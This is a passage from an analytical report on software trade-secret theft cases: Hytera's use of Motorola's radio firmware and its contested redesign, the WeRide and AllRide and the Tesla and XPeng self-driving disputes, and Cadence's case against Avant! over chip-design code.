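The stolen firmware was of little use until Hytera had a radio to put it in. In the email about the missing prototype, G.S. Kok also wrote that the circuit blocks still needed merging and that the device needed a new board layout. Hytera had to design the boards, connect them to the code, add a keypad and screen, test the result and make sure it worked with other companies' radios, whereas Sinovel had to do almost none of this.

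Adding Motorola's modules to Hytera's existing program would have been slow and unreliable, because every part of that program affected every other part. Hytera instead adopted Motorola's architecture and rebuilt its own program around it. Cohen and Levinthal warn that hired experts do not know their new employer's products. This mattered less at Hytera because it made its product resemble the one its recruits already knew.

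Hytera's spending suggests that plenty of work remained after the theft. According to the findings that Hytera reprinted, it spent $12.6 million on research and development before it launched its first DMR radio. At the $3,992 a month that Motorola paid for an engineer in China, that would pay for about 3,150 months of work, or 130 engineers for two years. This is only a rough guide, because some of the money probably went on the failed project before the theft, and the court did not trust Hytera's research accounts in general.

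Two years was still fast by the standards of the industry. Motorola's engineers testified that 87 people had spent a total of 9,468 months on the source code, or about nine years each on average. Hytera was the second company to enter the DMR market, after Motorola, so the two-year delay did not put it behind any other rival.

### Errors copied along with the code

Two companies that write firmware for the same standard will produce some similar code without any copying. The standard fixes the format of messages and much of their timing, and there may be only a few sensible ways to write a given routine. A defendant can therefore offer an innocent explanation for much of the similarity.

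Matching mistakes are much harder to explain. Hamilton reports that minor coding errors in Motorola's code appeared in exactly the same places in Hytera's. No standard requires an error, and an engineer has no reason to choose one. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one independent program in 50 would contain a particular harmless slip. If the slips are unrelated, the chance that a program contains five of them by accident is one in more than 300 million. A handful of small errors can therefore be stronger evidence of copying than thousands of matching lines that work.

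Some of the copying was cruder. Hytera took Motorola's entire XCMP (Extended Control and Management Protocol) module and renamed it HRCP, according to Stephen Wicker, another of Motorola's experts. Hytera's engineers also passed around Motorola's documents, sometimes without even replacing the logo with Hytera's. More than 1,600 of the documents were still in Hytera's databases at the trial, over ten years later.

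Anyone could buy a Hytera radio, but its memory held only the executable, where a renamed module looks much like any other code. According to Motorola Solutions' *History of Case*, Motorola sued over trade secrets in March 2017 and found the copied source code only during pretrial discovery. Motorola added copyright claims in July 2018, about eight years after the radios first went on sale.

Motorola may have suspected the theft much earlier. Hytera cites internal Motorola emails to argue that Motorola had strong suspicions from the start and waited to sue until Hytera had become a serious competitor. Hytera also says that it learned of the thefts only from the lawsuit, which is hard to reconcile with Chen's personal handling of the recruitment. It says that it recovered and handed over the contents of a hard drive that one of the engineers had tried to erase. But according to Hamilton's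 account of the litigation, Hytera deleted stolen documents that it should have produced and submitted fabricated evidence about its research costs.

### How much of the radio was Motorola's

Motorola argued that it should receive all of Hytera's profits because the radios could not work without the stolen code. Wicker testified that three of the copied libraries were used throughout the firmware and that the radios "simply would not function" without them. Even the files that Hytera's own staff had written relied on Motorola's libraries. Barbara Frederiksen-Cross, an expert for Hytera, agreed that the libraries Hytera claimed as its own would not work without the stolen code.

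Hytera replied that part of the profits came from its own engineering. Its lawyers told the jury that only 4 percent of the code was contaminated. Its experts said that without the theft it could have launched its radios about six months later, and Frederiksen-Cross estimated that rewriting the copied libraries would take between 1.7 and 6.4 months. Norgle rejected these figures, in part because Frederiksen-Cross had based hers on line counts, a method that an authority she relied on had called close to malpractice. Line counts don't measure how hard a passage was to write or how much else depends on it.

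Motorola and Hytera were answering different questions, and each had a point. Motorola's evidence shows that Hytera depended on the stolen code, but not what share of a customer's payment was for that code rather than for the casing, the sales network or features that Hytera had added. A radio also depends on its battery, but that does not entitle the battery maker to all the profits. Hytera's 4 percent figure is weak evidence about dependence if the other 96 percent cannot run alone. The appeals court ordered the trial court to hear Hytera's argument about its own contribution when it recalculated the copyright damages, but left the trade-secret damages as they were.

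Another measure of the benefit is the research cost that Hytera avoided, which James Malackowski, Motorola's damages expert, estimated at $73.6 million. He chose seven non-overlapping trade secrets from the 21, added up the months of engineering work Motorola had put into them, and multiplied the total by the monthly cost of a Motorola engineer in China.

| Stolen material | Months of engineering work | Cost avoided, in millions of dollars |
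|---|---|---|
| Source code of the radios | 9,468 | 37.8 |
| Repeaters, which relay signals over a wider area | 3,248 | 13.0 |
| Hardware | 2,700 | 10.8 |
| Protocol stack | 1,512 | 6.0 |
| XCMP | 720 | 2.9 |
| Testing methods | 720 | 2.9 |
| Connectivity | 65 | 0.3 |
| Total | 18,433 | 73.6 |

The source code accounts for about half the total. Hardware designs and testing methods together make up nearly a fifth, and a thief who copied only the firmware would have had to develop those himself.

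The result depends heavily on the inputs. Hytera's economist, Debra Aron, estimated 7,920 months of work at $1,638 per engineer per month, or only about $13 million. Norgle found Hytera's wage records erratic and the document behind the lower total incomplete, so he accepted Malackowski's figure. Nobody can check either method's assumption about how much of Motorola's effort Hytera would have needed. A follower knows the product is possible and can study a finished example. But Hytera's engineers were less experienced with DMR, and Rangan thought they would have needed at least as much development time as Motorola.

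Avoided cost also leaves out the value of reaching the market early. By mid-2019, Hytera had earned $734.1 million in revenue from these radios and, by the court's calculation, about $272 million in profit, nearly four times what it had saved on research. Norgle awarded the profits without adding the avoided cost, because the savings were already part of Hytera's profits and Motorola would have collected the same money twice.

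### The redesign of 2020 and 2021

The jury found against Hytera on 14 February 2020. That spring Hytera began redesigning its firmware, and about 18 months later, in October 2021, it launched a new line of radios, the H-Series, in Europe. When the radios reached the United States two months later, company representatives said Hytera had redesigned them "from the ground up" in a clean room.

In a clean-room redesign, engineers usually write the new program from a description of the old one prepared by a separate group. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found that Hytera had used this method for only part of its redesign. Hytera had started from an unreleased version of its firmware called Gen 2, which came from the same earlier firmware as that of a radio covered by Motorola's claims at trial.

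Two outsiders led the project: Andy Grimmett, a software engineer who had testified for Hytera, and Cameron McDonald, a consultant. About 100 Hytera engineers worked on it. Grimmett and McDonald went through Gen 2 module by module and compared it with what Motorola had said at the trial. They preferred to delete any code that looked like a problem. If the radio needed the function, they looked for an open-source or commercial substitute, and they asked the clean room for new code only if none existed.

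| Team | Task | Contact with the old code |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Chose what to change and checked the results | Grimmett and McDonald had studied the old code and the trial record |
| Cleanup | Deleted old modules and fitted in substitutes | Included engineers who had worked on the earlier radios |
| Specification | Described what each new module had to do | Included engineers who knew the stolen material |
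| Development | Wrote new modules from the descriptions | Worked in isolation, without those engineers |
| Integration and testing | Assembled the complete program | Included an engineer who had worked on the old protocol software |

Pacold accepted that some contact of this kind is unavoidable, since somebody has to read the old program to describe it. She objected that the engineers who knew the old code also shaped the new code. The cleanup team wrote some new code itself to connect the substitutes to the rest of the program. One member of the specification team, who wrote many of the descriptions, had worked on the infringing radios. The original Gen 2 code stayed on a server that several of the exposed engineers could use throughout. McDonald, who was supposed to guard against contamination, testified that he had not been at Hytera during the redesign and saw only the end product.

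By Hytera's count, the redesign removed more than 500,000 of Gen 2's 1.3 million lines and added more than 300,000. If those round numbers are close, about 800,000 of the 1.1 million lines in the finished program, or more than 70 percent, came from Gen 2. That doesn't measure how much Motorola code remained, because many of those lines were Hytera's own work. The deletions don't measure how much Motorola code was removed either, because some of the deleted lines only recorded the history of earlier revisions and did nothing in the radio.

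A planning spreadsheet from March 2020 listed at least eight of Motorola's trade secrets that Hytera did not plan to rewrite, including the protocol stack, the architecture and the signal-processing framework. Wicker compared the old and new programs and found that some other changes were cosmetic. Engineers had renamed functions, moved instructions between files, and merged nested data structures into simpler ones that did the same job. Grimmett admitted that a testing document for the H-Series appeared to contain information he had told the teams to remove.

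Pacold ruled in August 2025 that the H-Series was substantially the same product as the radios from the trial. Because the architecture was a stolen trade secret, replacing modules within it did not make the product independent. She also treated the speed of the redesign as evidence. Rangan had called 18 months "very aggressive" and expected an independent effort to take about as long as Motorola's had. Pacold concluded that the redesign went faster because the engineers already knew which problems to solve. She held Hytera in contempt of an earlier order to pay Motorola a royalty on each radio, and ordered it to pay $59.3 million in royalties and $11.2 million in interest.

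### Hytera's answer

Hytera argued that Motorola had no monopoly on the general idea of layered, modular firmware. At the trial, Motorola's own witness had defined the secrets as Motorola's specific way of implementing such ideas, so Hytera thought replacing the specific code was enough. It said it had removed the renamed XCMP code and the whole connectivity layer. It had also replaced two middleware modules with a single new one, which the isolated team wrote. Hytera said the spreadsheet dated from the first week of an 18-month project and did not reflect what the engineers later did.

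Grimmett defended starting from Gen 2 on the grounds that it contained a large body of Hytera's own software, which Motorola had never accused anyone of stealing. Starting from nothing would have meant discarding that software. But he conceded that Gen 2 was "not clean", and another of Hytera's experts called the process a hybrid that fell short of the gold standard.

This defence is stronger than the contempt ruling suggests. The DMR standard requires radios to do many of the same things, so similar function is weak evidence of copying. The evidence about how Hytera carried out the redesign is more damaging. The appeals judges also had doubts, though perhaps more about the law than the engineering. Law360's *7th Circ. Questions Contempt On Hytera Radio Redesign* had reported by July 2026 that the judges seemed unsure whether the royalty order covered the H-Series. The appeals court seems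 not to have ruled by early December 2026.

### Could Hytera manage without Motorola?

Hytera had little trouble repairing and changing the stolen code. It sold radios based on the code for almost ten years and released new models as late as January 2019. The Gen 2 version supported a more advanced level of the DMR standard and ran on a newer chip, although Wicker thought the new chip differed very little from the old one. He also acknowledged that Gen 2 was "light years away from" the firmware of the older radios. Pacold mentions no second theft of a newer Motorola release. But former Motorola engineers helped Hytera in the early years, so it did not gain all of this ability by studying the files.

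The isolated team wrote working substitutes for some of the stolen code, including the new middleware module and the voice-activated transmission feature, which was missing when the H-Series went on sale and returned later. But more than a decade after the theft, Hytera had still not produced a comparable radio that used none of Motorola's work.

That does not prove that Hytera was unable to redesign the code from scratch. Until 2017 it had no commercial reason to replace code that worked, and in 2020 it wanted a new product quickly. Pacold noted that none of Hytera's witnesses had called a redesign technically impossible, and she attributed the decision not to do one to business reasons. Rangan believed that Hytera could not have done it in any commercially reasonable time, but no one has tested this.

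Hytera needed to replace the stolen code mainly because it wanted to sell radios in countries where Motorola could sue. A thief beyond the reach of the courts, such as an intelligence service, would not have that problem. For such a thief, it would be enough to keep the stolen code running and extend it without help from its makers, as Hytera did for years.

### The civil and criminal cases

The jury had awarded Motorola $764.6 million, which Norgle cut to $543.7 million. In July 2024 the appeals court upheld $407.4 million for the trade secrets, two-thirds of which was punishment. It sent back the remaining $136.3 million, for copyright infringement, to be recalculated, and expected that amount to fall, perhaps to a tenth. Motorola had copies of its database on servers around the world and could not show that the engineers in Malaysia had used the copy in Illinois, so American copyright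 law did not cover Hytera's foreign sales. The court also told the trial judge to reconsider a permanent ban on the infringing radios, which Norgle had refused during the pandemic.

Collecting the money has been slow. Hytera failed to deposit about $49 million in royalties in July 2022 and paid only in September 2023, after Pacold decided to bar it from selling two-way radios worldwide until it complied. In June 2022, Hytera had also asked a court in Shenzhen to declare that the H-Series contained none of Motorola's secrets. Motorola learned of that case 17 months later, and Pacold ordered Hytera to withdraw it.

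American prosecutors brought criminal charges as well. Hytera pleaded guilty in January 2025 to conspiring to steal trade secrets.

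## Self-driving software: WeRide and AllRide, Tesla and XPeng

In the Sinovel and Hytera cases, investigators found the stolen code in the thief's products. Nobody has publicly shown the same in two disputes over self-driving cars. In the first, an American judge thought it likely that the start-up AllRide had used code from its rival WeRide, partly because AllRide had a capable car so soon. AllRide then turned out to have destroyed most of its early email, and the question never reached a trial. In the second, an engineer admitted copying the source code of Tesla's Autopilot before he joined the Chinese carmaker XPeng, but two years of litigation produced no public evidence that XPeng used it.

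### Ten weeks at AllRide

Jing Wang left the Chinese technology company Baidu in early 2017 to found WeRide with four others. WeRide's board removed him as chief executive in January 2018. According to WeRide, he then set up AllRide to compete with it. Wang at first denied any role there, although his wife owned AllRide's parent company. He officially became its chief executive in July 2019. WeRide's director of hardware, Kun Huang, moved to AllRide in August 2018.

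At a recruiting event in Nanjing on 22 October 2018, AllRide showed a video of one of its cars. Matthew Walter, a robotics expert WeRide hired, saw five advanced capabilities in it: the car drove with nobody in the driver's seat, steered and braked smoothly, used a detailed map, stopped for pedestrians, and changed lanes to pass a slower vehicle.

Walter thought it impossible to develop all this independently in the ten weeks since Huang's last day at WeRide, even if Huang had joined a fully equipped research staff. Just writing the basic modules needed to put a car on the road with a safety driver can take weeks. Engineers must then repeatedly test and correct the software, and a company can speed this up only by hiring very many people. WeRide said its own code had taken many engineers 18 months and more than $45 million.

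The ten-week figure depends on where the count starts. The dates below come from Judge Edward Davila's March 2019 preliminary injunction and his later sanctions ruling, *WeRide Corp. et al v. Huang et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020).

| Possible starting point | Date in 2018 | Weeks until AllRide showed the video |
|---|---|---|
| Huang begins to download more WeRide data than usual | Early May | About 24 |
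| Earliest start of AllRide's work, as its lawyers suggested | About 11 June | 19 |
| AllRide incorporates in Delaware | 19 July | 14 |
| Huang opens WeRide's code repository and, hours later, an AllRide account | 24 July | 13 |
| Huang copies 1,192 files to a USB device | 7 August | 11 |
| Huang's last day at WeRide | 13 August | 10 |

AllRide's lawyers gave no evidence for the June date. Davila was unimpressed, since AllRide presumably knew when its own work had begun. Huang said he had joined engineers who were already developing the technology, but he did not say how many there were or how long they had been working on it.

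WeRide's 18 months are not a fair comparison either, because they cover all its code. Davila's order gives no date by which WeRide's cars could first do the same five things. WeRide tested a driverless car on a closed track on 12 May 2017, which AllRide counted as five or six weeks after WeRide's founding, and on a public road on 24 June. WeRide replied that those tests were not comparable to what the video showed.

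### Speed as evidence of theft

Judge Davila found WeRide likely to win its trade-secret claims against Huang and AllRide, and barred them from using its code. At that stage a judge can rely on hearsay and does not need full proof. Citing earlier cases, Davila noted that implausibly fast development can contribute to a finding of misappropriation. Judge Pacold later reasoned similarly about Hytera's 18-month redesign.

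This is sensible reasoning for a court, but it already assumes that thieves can use stolen code quickly, so the AllRide case can't be used to prove that they can. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one honest start-up in 50 could make such a video in ten weeks, and that one thief in four could. The video would then multiply the odds of theft by 12.5. If only one thief in 50 could do it, however, the video would be no evidence of theft.

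Victims also have more reason to sue rivals that progress quickly, which further biases the known cases towards thefts that worked. Tesla made a similar argument in a 2025 lawsuit against a former engineer on its humanoid robot, Fortune (2025) reported. According to the complaint, his start-up, Proception, incorporated less than a week after he left and publicly claimed a success within five months.

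Speed can have innocent causes, and WeRide is an example. By its own account, it reached a public road test faster than any other company in its field. Baidu sued WeRide and Wang for trade-secret theft that December, and later settled with WeRide. Huang said that WeRide had taken much of its early code from open-source software, which anyone may use, and AllRide later said the same about its own code.

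WeRide also had evidence that did not depend on speed. In the four months before 6 May 2018, Huang downloaded more than 400 megabytes on only one day, but he did so on at least four days in the following three months. On the day he copied the 1,192 files, he also deleted files from one company laptop and erased another. However, WeRide's examiners had found none of its ten claimed trade secrets on the USB device. The downloads and deletions make it more likely that Huang took something, but not that AllRide's car ran on it.

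The evidence that AllRide used WeRide's code was mostly the position of a radar. AllRide mounted it at the front and centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most designs put it in the front bumper or near the rear-view mirror. Walter saw no inherent benefit in the roof position, and said that WeRide's code for perceiving the road would be useful only with the radar there. AllRide pointed to a Waymo car with a radar on its roof, but Waymo's sat further back. The match suggests that AllRide used the code, but Huang had run WeRide's hardware team and could have repeated a familiar layout without it.

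### The missing emails

AllRide said it had moved quickly because it built on Autoware, an open-source program for self-driving cars, and used waypoint files. A waypoint file lists places for a car to go and the speeds to drive at. One of AllRide's experts thought the lane change in the video was possible with AllRide's code, waypoints and a remote control. Another thought a slightly modified Autoware could perform all the manoeuvres, though he had not examined AllRide's code.

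If AllRide was right, its car was much less impressive than Walter believed. A car that changes lanes at a point chosen in advance does not need software that interprets the traffic around it, so filming one within ten weeks would not be remarkable.

But AllRide's own engineer, Yahui Liu, had testified that the car measured the speed of the vehicle ahead and changed lanes if that vehicle was slow enough. Walter examined the code AllRide handed over and concluded that it could not do this. WeRide argued that the code was fake. AllRide had not kept the waypoint files, so nobody could rerun the demonstration.

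The emails might have settled the matter. Huang had asked AllRide's engineers for weekly reports that named the code files they worked on, but AllRide could produce none from before November 2018. A co-founder had set the mail server to delete everything after 90 days, which AllRide said saved a few hundred dollars a month. The setting stayed on until June 2019, nearly three months after Davila had ordered AllRide to preserve its files. AllRide recovered at most 582 emails for each month from July 2018 to February 2019, and at least 4,116 for each of the next six months.

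Davila also found that Huang had tampered with source code on his AllRide laptop in the two days before he had to surrender it. Huang replied that the altered files were open-source code. Experts for both WeRide and AllRide agreed that the code left on the laptop did not work.

On 16 April 2020 Davila threw out the defences of AllRide, Huang and Wang and put them in default, so they could no longer contest liability. He called the amount of destruction "staggering" and concluded that it was intentional. But he expressly did not find that AllRide had handed over fake code, and he wrote that the case could no longer be resolved on its merits. The default was a penalty for destroying evidence and does not establish what software the car in the video was running.

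The parties settled three weeks later. Davila dismissed the case for good, cancelled the injunction and awarded no further sanctions, and each side paid its own legal costs, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Dismissal of All Claims and Counterclaims Pursuant to FRCP 41(a)(2)* (2020). Even the preliminary finding of likely theft is therefore no longer in force.

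The destruction makes it more plausible that AllRide had something to hide. If it was hiding WeRide's code, the time to first run was at most 10 to 24 weeks, depending on when Huang took the code. That is comparable to Sinovel's 87 days. AllRide had shown only a video, so there is no time to product to report.

### Cao's copy of Autopilot

Guangzhi Cao worked on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, from 2017 until 4 January 2019. He then became head of perception at XMotors, XPeng's American affiliate, responsible for software that recognises a car's surroundings. In testimony summarised by TechNode (2020), he admitted that he had cloned the entire Autopilot source code repository to his personal computer without asking permission. Tesla said he had copied more than 300,000 files to his personal iCloud account.

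Cao denied using the files for XMotors. He said that Tesla's engineers routinely kept work on their own devices and that he had tried to delete everything before he left. The law firm Steptoe reports in a study of the case that he also admitted copying material to a thumb drive, which he said he had smashed with a hammer and flushed down a toilet. Tesla found this unbelievable for someone with his technical expertise. It also called the iCloud deletions meaningless, because files deleted from iCloud can be recovered for at least 30 days.

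The timing of the copying could help show what Cao intended, but accounts of Tesla's allegations differ on when it happened. SiliconANGLE's *Former Tesla engineer admits uploading Autopilot source code but denies wrongdoing* (2019) reports an allegation that he began uploading thousands of files after XPeng offered him the job in November 2018. TechNode describes copying over the nine months before he left, and Steptoe describes backups throughout his employment. If the copying began long before the job offer, that would fit Cao's claim that it was a habit, but he could still have decided later to use the files.

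Tesla sued Cao on 21 March 2019 but never sued XPeng or XMotors. XMotors put him on leave the same day and had his devices copied for examination. He had worked there for at most 11 weeks.

### The search of XMotors

XMotors gave Tesla a copy of Cao's work laptop and more than 12,000 documents, according to *XPeng Files Motion To Quash, Responds To Tesla's 'Overreach'* (Moloughney, 2020). Cao had copied Autopilot code onto a SanDisk drive, and someone had plugged a SanDisk thumb drive into the laptop. Tesla argued that it "could be the same" drive, but SanDisk is a popular brand, so this proves little.

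In January 2020 Tesla asked for XMotors' entire repository of self-driving code and copies of the hard drives of XPeng's chief executive and president. XPeng called the request a fishing expedition by a larger competitor. Tesla replied that it only wanted to check for anything resembling its own code.

In *Tesla, Inc. v. Cao* (2020), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered XMotors to hand over the source code, the logs of changes to it and copies of employees' computers. He excluded the computers of people whom XMotors did not employ, including the two executives in China, because Tesla had not shown that XMotors had legal control over them. He also refused Tesla access to grand jury material about another XMotors recruit, whom prosecutors had accused of stealing from Apple, calling its relevance speculative. In June he sent the source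 code to a neutral reviewer.

InsideEVs' *Comparison Of Source Codes Proves Xpeng Didn't Use Tesla IP* says the reviewer found no Tesla technology in XPeng's system, but cites no report. It also reprints statements from XMotors and Cao, neither of which mentions the reviewer. XMotors said only that Tesla had failed to show credible evidence that XMotors ever possessed Tesla's information. Court-ordered secrecy might explain why XMotors did not mention such a favourable result, but without the report, the word "proves" in the title is too strong.

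Tesla and Cao settled on 15 April 2021, the deadline for Tesla to ask for a ruling without a trial. Cao apologised to Tesla and paid it an undisclosed sum, which Ren calls a token payment in *Tesla drops lawsuit against former engineer, ending theft allegations*. According to the court documents, Cao admitted copying the code but said he had kept it inadvertently and had not disclosed it to XPeng or anyone else. XPeng said it had developed its system independently.

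### Code built around one maker's cars

Tesla's *Complaint* (2019) said Cao might be using "all the source code needed to replicate" Autopilot. This probably overstates how much the source code alone could have helped XPeng, because a self-driving program depends heavily on the car it runs in and on the data that trained it.

A car's software combines readings from several sensors, so it needs the exact direction in which each one points. If a radar points one degree away from the direction set in the software, a vehicle 100 metres ahead appears about 1.7 metres to one side of its true position, roughly half a lane. An engineer can correct that fairly easily by changing a setting.

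A different kind of sensor is a much bigger problem. In November 2020 XPeng announced that it would add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and presented this as evidence that it was taking its own approach (Moloughney, 2020, *Xpeng Calls Musk's Tweets 'Bullying' Tactics, Isn't Taking It Anymore*). Tesla's Autopilot relied mainly on cameras and did not use lidar, so its code would have been little help with lidar. The code would have suited XPeng's earlier cars better, since they used cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors.

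Self-driving software relies heavily on neural networks to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, and what these networks have learned is stored in their weights, not in the source code. It is unclear whether Cao's copy included any weights. If it didn't, XPeng would have had to train the network on recordings from its own cars. Any weights in the copy would have been trained on images from Tesla's cameras, at the height and angle where Tesla mounts them, and on the roads where Tesla collected its data. XPeng, however, was selling cars in China and advertised its system as tailor-made for congested Chinese traffic.

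Stolen driving software may also need new maps and changes to run on a different chip. Some systems use detailed maps made by driving test cars through an area again and again. A stolen map of San Francisco is useless in Guangzhou, although the program that makes the maps might be valuable there. The car's computer must also process pictures as fast as its cameras take them. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves about 33 milliseconds for each one. If a program needs 30 milliseconds per picture on one maker's chip but 50 on another's, engineers have to simplify it or rewrite parts of it for the second chip.

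A start-up can avoid some of these problems by designing its car to match the code, much as Hytera rebuilt its firmware around Motorola's architecture. AllRide was a new company developing cars for the same Chinese market as WeRide, and it had hired WeRide's head of hardware. XPeng had already started mass production of its first car in November 2018, so rearranging its sensors to suit Tesla's code would have been expensive. On these grounds alone, WeRide's theory was more plausible than Tesla's.

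Parts of a large code repository would still be useful for any car. Test cases, tools for labelling images and notes on past failures could all save a competitor months of work without being part of the program that drives the car.

### What the failure to find Tesla's code means

XPeng's cars seem unlikely to have run Tesla's code, because Tesla's search found none and would probably have found any large blocks that had been copied. Tesla had two years, a strong motive and a court order for XPeng's source code and its change logs. A reviewer can also recognise copied code by the errors it shares with the original, as in Hytera's radios. XPeng would also have known that using the code was risky, since Tesla sued within 11 weeks of Cao's departure.

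The search was much less able to detect borrowed ideas. An engineer who has studied a rival's program can write his own version that shares no text with it, and he may remember which approaches failed without having any files. The search also could not reach files on computers in China that XMotors did not control. Cao denied passing anything on, and no public evidence contradicts him, but the search could not have ruled out that he did.

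The case also provides no evidence of how hard stolen code is to use, because there is no sign that XPeng tried to use the copy in the iCloud account. For the same reason, it gives no time to first run. If XPeng's engineers had spent a year trying to run Autopilot on their cars and given up, that would be valuable evidence that such code transfers badly.

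## Cadence and Avant!: chip-design software

The stolen code in the earlier cases had to work inside a turbine, a radio or a car. Chip-design software runs on an ordinary computer and is itself the product, so a thief does not have to build anything to go with it. In 1991 four senior employees left Cadence Design Systems, a California maker of this software, and founded a competitor later named Avant! (pronounced "ah-VAN-tee"). One of the founders copied source code from Cadence, and it ended up in Avant!'s early products. Avant! and its new owner eventually paid Cadence $460 million, but by then Avant! had replaced the copied code and held about half the market.

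### What place-and-route software does

A chip designer starts with a logical description of what the chip should do, such as adding two numbers and storing the result. Design tools turn this description into a detailed map of where each transistor goes on the silicon and how the transistors connect (Anthony, 2002, *Statement of Commissioner Sheila F. Anthony*, Federal Trade Commission). Place-and-route software draws the map by choosing a position for every component and then finding a path for every wire.

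Both steps are hard because there are many possibilities. Ten components can fill ten positions in about 3.6 million ways, and twenty can fill twenty positions in more than two billion billion. Chips in the 1990s had thousands or even millions of transistors. A program can't try every arrangement, so it might start with a rough one and keep improving it, for instance by swapping two components if that shortens the wires. Long wires slow the chip down, and two wires on the same layer cannot cross without touching.

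The placing and routing programs share a database that records each component, its position and its connections. The placing program stores the positions there, and the routing program reads them. Avant! copied Cadence's code for this kind of work, which was part of a product called Design Framework II.

According to Avant!'s 2001 annual report, the company's products ran on UNIX workstations from makers such as Hewlett-Packard and Sun, and American customers usually asked for electronic delivery. Anyone with the source code and one of these workstations could compile and run the program. Hytera, by contrast, had to design circuit boards before it could sell anything.

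The software still has to keep up with the chip factories, because each new manufacturing process makes components smaller and brings new rules for arranging them. In October 1998 Avant! and the chip manufacturer TSMC (1998) announced that they had matched Avant!'s tools to TSMC's new 0.18-micron process. According to Avant!'s annual report, chips had grown within a few years from 2 million gates (small circuits that each carry out one logical step) to 20 million. Code copied in 1991 would not have sold for long without constant improvement.

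### A familiar bug

The new company first called itself ArcSys and sold a place-and-route program named ArcCell. In March 1994 Gerald Hsu, a Cadence vice president, resigned to join it. Cadence feared he would reveal its business secrets and threatened to sue. According to the California Supreme Court's opinion in *Cadence Design Systems v. Avant! Corp* (Moreno, 2002), the companies settled in June 1994 and released each other from all existing claims, including any they did not know about. They apparently did not discuss source code.

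In the summer of 1995 a Cadence engineer noticed an error in ArcCell that resembled one he had made several years earlier in Design Framework II. BestHub, a website that retells the case, says it was a misplaced colon in an error message. Cypress Semiconductor, a customer of both companies, then let an expert compare their products, according to Cadence's lawyer, Jeffrey Chanin, whom Osterwalder quoted in a 2002 Daily Journal article. The Dutch trade magazine Computable described what was probably the same comparison. It found more than 4,000 identical strings of characters in a Cadence program and an unreleased version of ArcCell, along with the same spelling mistakes. Such a comparison can work without the source code, because an executable still contains any text the program displays.

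In December 1995 the Santa Clara County district attorney had Avant!'s headquarters searched. Investigators seized a log showing that an Avant! founder who had worked at Cadence copied Cadence's source code line by line in 1991. Cadence sued Avant! that December.

There may also have been later thefts. Chanin said that another Cadence engineer, Mitsuru Igusa, copied information about the company's code when he left, around the time of the Cypress comparison. According to the prosecutor, Igusa then worked in an office two blocks from Avant!, funded by a "slush fund" that Avant! executives provided. He was eventually sentenced to a year in jail. If Avant! needed newer Cadence code, that would be evidence that it could not sustain its product on its own. But it is unclear whether anything Igusa took reached a product, and Avant! denied using any Cadence material taken after the 1994 settlement.

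### Time to product

The log gives the year of the copying, but the published opinions do not give the month, or the date when the founder first had the code. Moreno notes that it is unclear whether the founder acquired the code improperly or had it legitimately and then misused it.

ArcCell's launch date is uncertain too. It was in use by the summer of 1995, so the time to product was less than five years. BestHub puts the launch about two years after the founding, which would make the time to product roughly two years, about the same as Hytera's. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reported in 1999 that Avant! had developed ArcCell after 1994, but that is hard to reconcile with the companies' agreement in court that Avant! had used the stolen code before the June 1994 settlement. Two years is therefore the better estimate, though BestHub is a weak source.

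The stolen code probably first ran much sooner. By 1991 the founder was already copying it line by line, and programmers normally compile and test code as they go. Most of the time before the launch probably went into writing the rest of the product.

### How much Avant! copied

Avant! argued that the copied part was small, but accounts of its argument differ. *Cadence Design Systems, Inc. v. Avant! Corp* (Pregerson, 1997), a federal appeals court opinion, reports Avant!'s claim that its software used at most 5 percent of Cadence's copyrighted code. *Avant! exposed to enjoining order on theft of database alone* (Asensio, 1997) reports the claim as 95 percent of Avant!'s own products being original. These claims are not equivalent, because the two companies' programs could differ in size. If Cadence's program had a million lines and Avant!'s had 200,000, then 5 percent of Cadence's program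 would be 50,000 lines, or a quarter of Avant!'s.

The trial judge, Ronald Whyte, made no finding about the proportion. When the criminal case came to trial in 2001, the legal news service Out-Law described the alleged theft as several hundred lines of source code, which would be a very small part of a large program.

Avant! also said that the copied code was "low-level" and mostly in the public domain, and that the code it had written itself was the important part. According to Asensio, the appeals judge Sidney Thomas replied, "If the 5% was so insignificant, why did they copy it?" Asensio, a short seller (an investor who profits when a company's shares fall), concluded that Avant! could not have written the code itself. But Avant! later wrote a replacement, so it more likely copied the code to save time. Four people starting a company have a strong reason to avoid spending their first year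 on a database that customers never see.

The stolen code may also have made Avant!'s products easier to sell, by making them familiar to engineers who already used Cadence's. Silicon Valley Research, a smaller competitor, alleged in a 2001 lawsuit that Cadence's secrets let Avant! develop its products faster and more cheaply and stay closer to Cadence's approach and interface. Avant! denied that the secrets gave it any advantage over Silicon Valley Research.

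### Whose engineering made it successful?

Dan Bookin, Avant!'s lawyer, told Osterwalder that the technology behind the product's success "did not come from Cadence". There is a good argument for this, since Cadence owned all of the copied code and still lost sales to Avant!, so the code cannot explain why customers preferred the newer program. They presumably preferred it for something Avant! had added, such as better placing and routing, or for its price or service.

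The argument is weaker if Avant! also took methods from Cadence, which would be harder to detect than copied text, as with Tesla and XPeng. Cadence believed that Avant! had taken some, including routing algorithms and a technique called Design Size Optimization. Avant! said that these algorithms were in the public domain, and the companies settled before a trial could decide the matter.

The other weakness is that the copied code helped provide the money and time that good engineering needs. Whyte found in March 1997 that the infringing software brought in 60 percent of Avant!'s income. Even if Avant! made every later improvement itself, sales of products that contained Cadence's code helped pay for that work.

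### Two replacements

Avant! replaced the copied code twice. The first attempt began after Cadence sued in December 1995 and produced a program called Aquarius. An independent expert wrote specifications from the passages that Cadence had identified as copied. Avant!'s engineers, supposedly without access to Cadence's code, then wrote new code from those specifications. Avant! stopped licensing ArcCell in mid-1996, so this clean-room redesign seems to have taken about six or seven months.

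Whyte thought the procedure was probably inadequate because Avant! could still draw on what it knew about the functions and basic structure of Cadence's code, and he had serious doubts about specifications based on that code. Judge Pacold later made a similar objection to Hytera's redesign. Whyte did not at first find that Aquarius contained copied code. In May 1998 he refused to ban it because Cadence had not offered enough proof, Tech Monitor reported, but he banned it on 7 December. Avant!'s annual report says that the bans on ArcCell and Aquarius rested on a judicial finding that both products incorporated Cadence's code.

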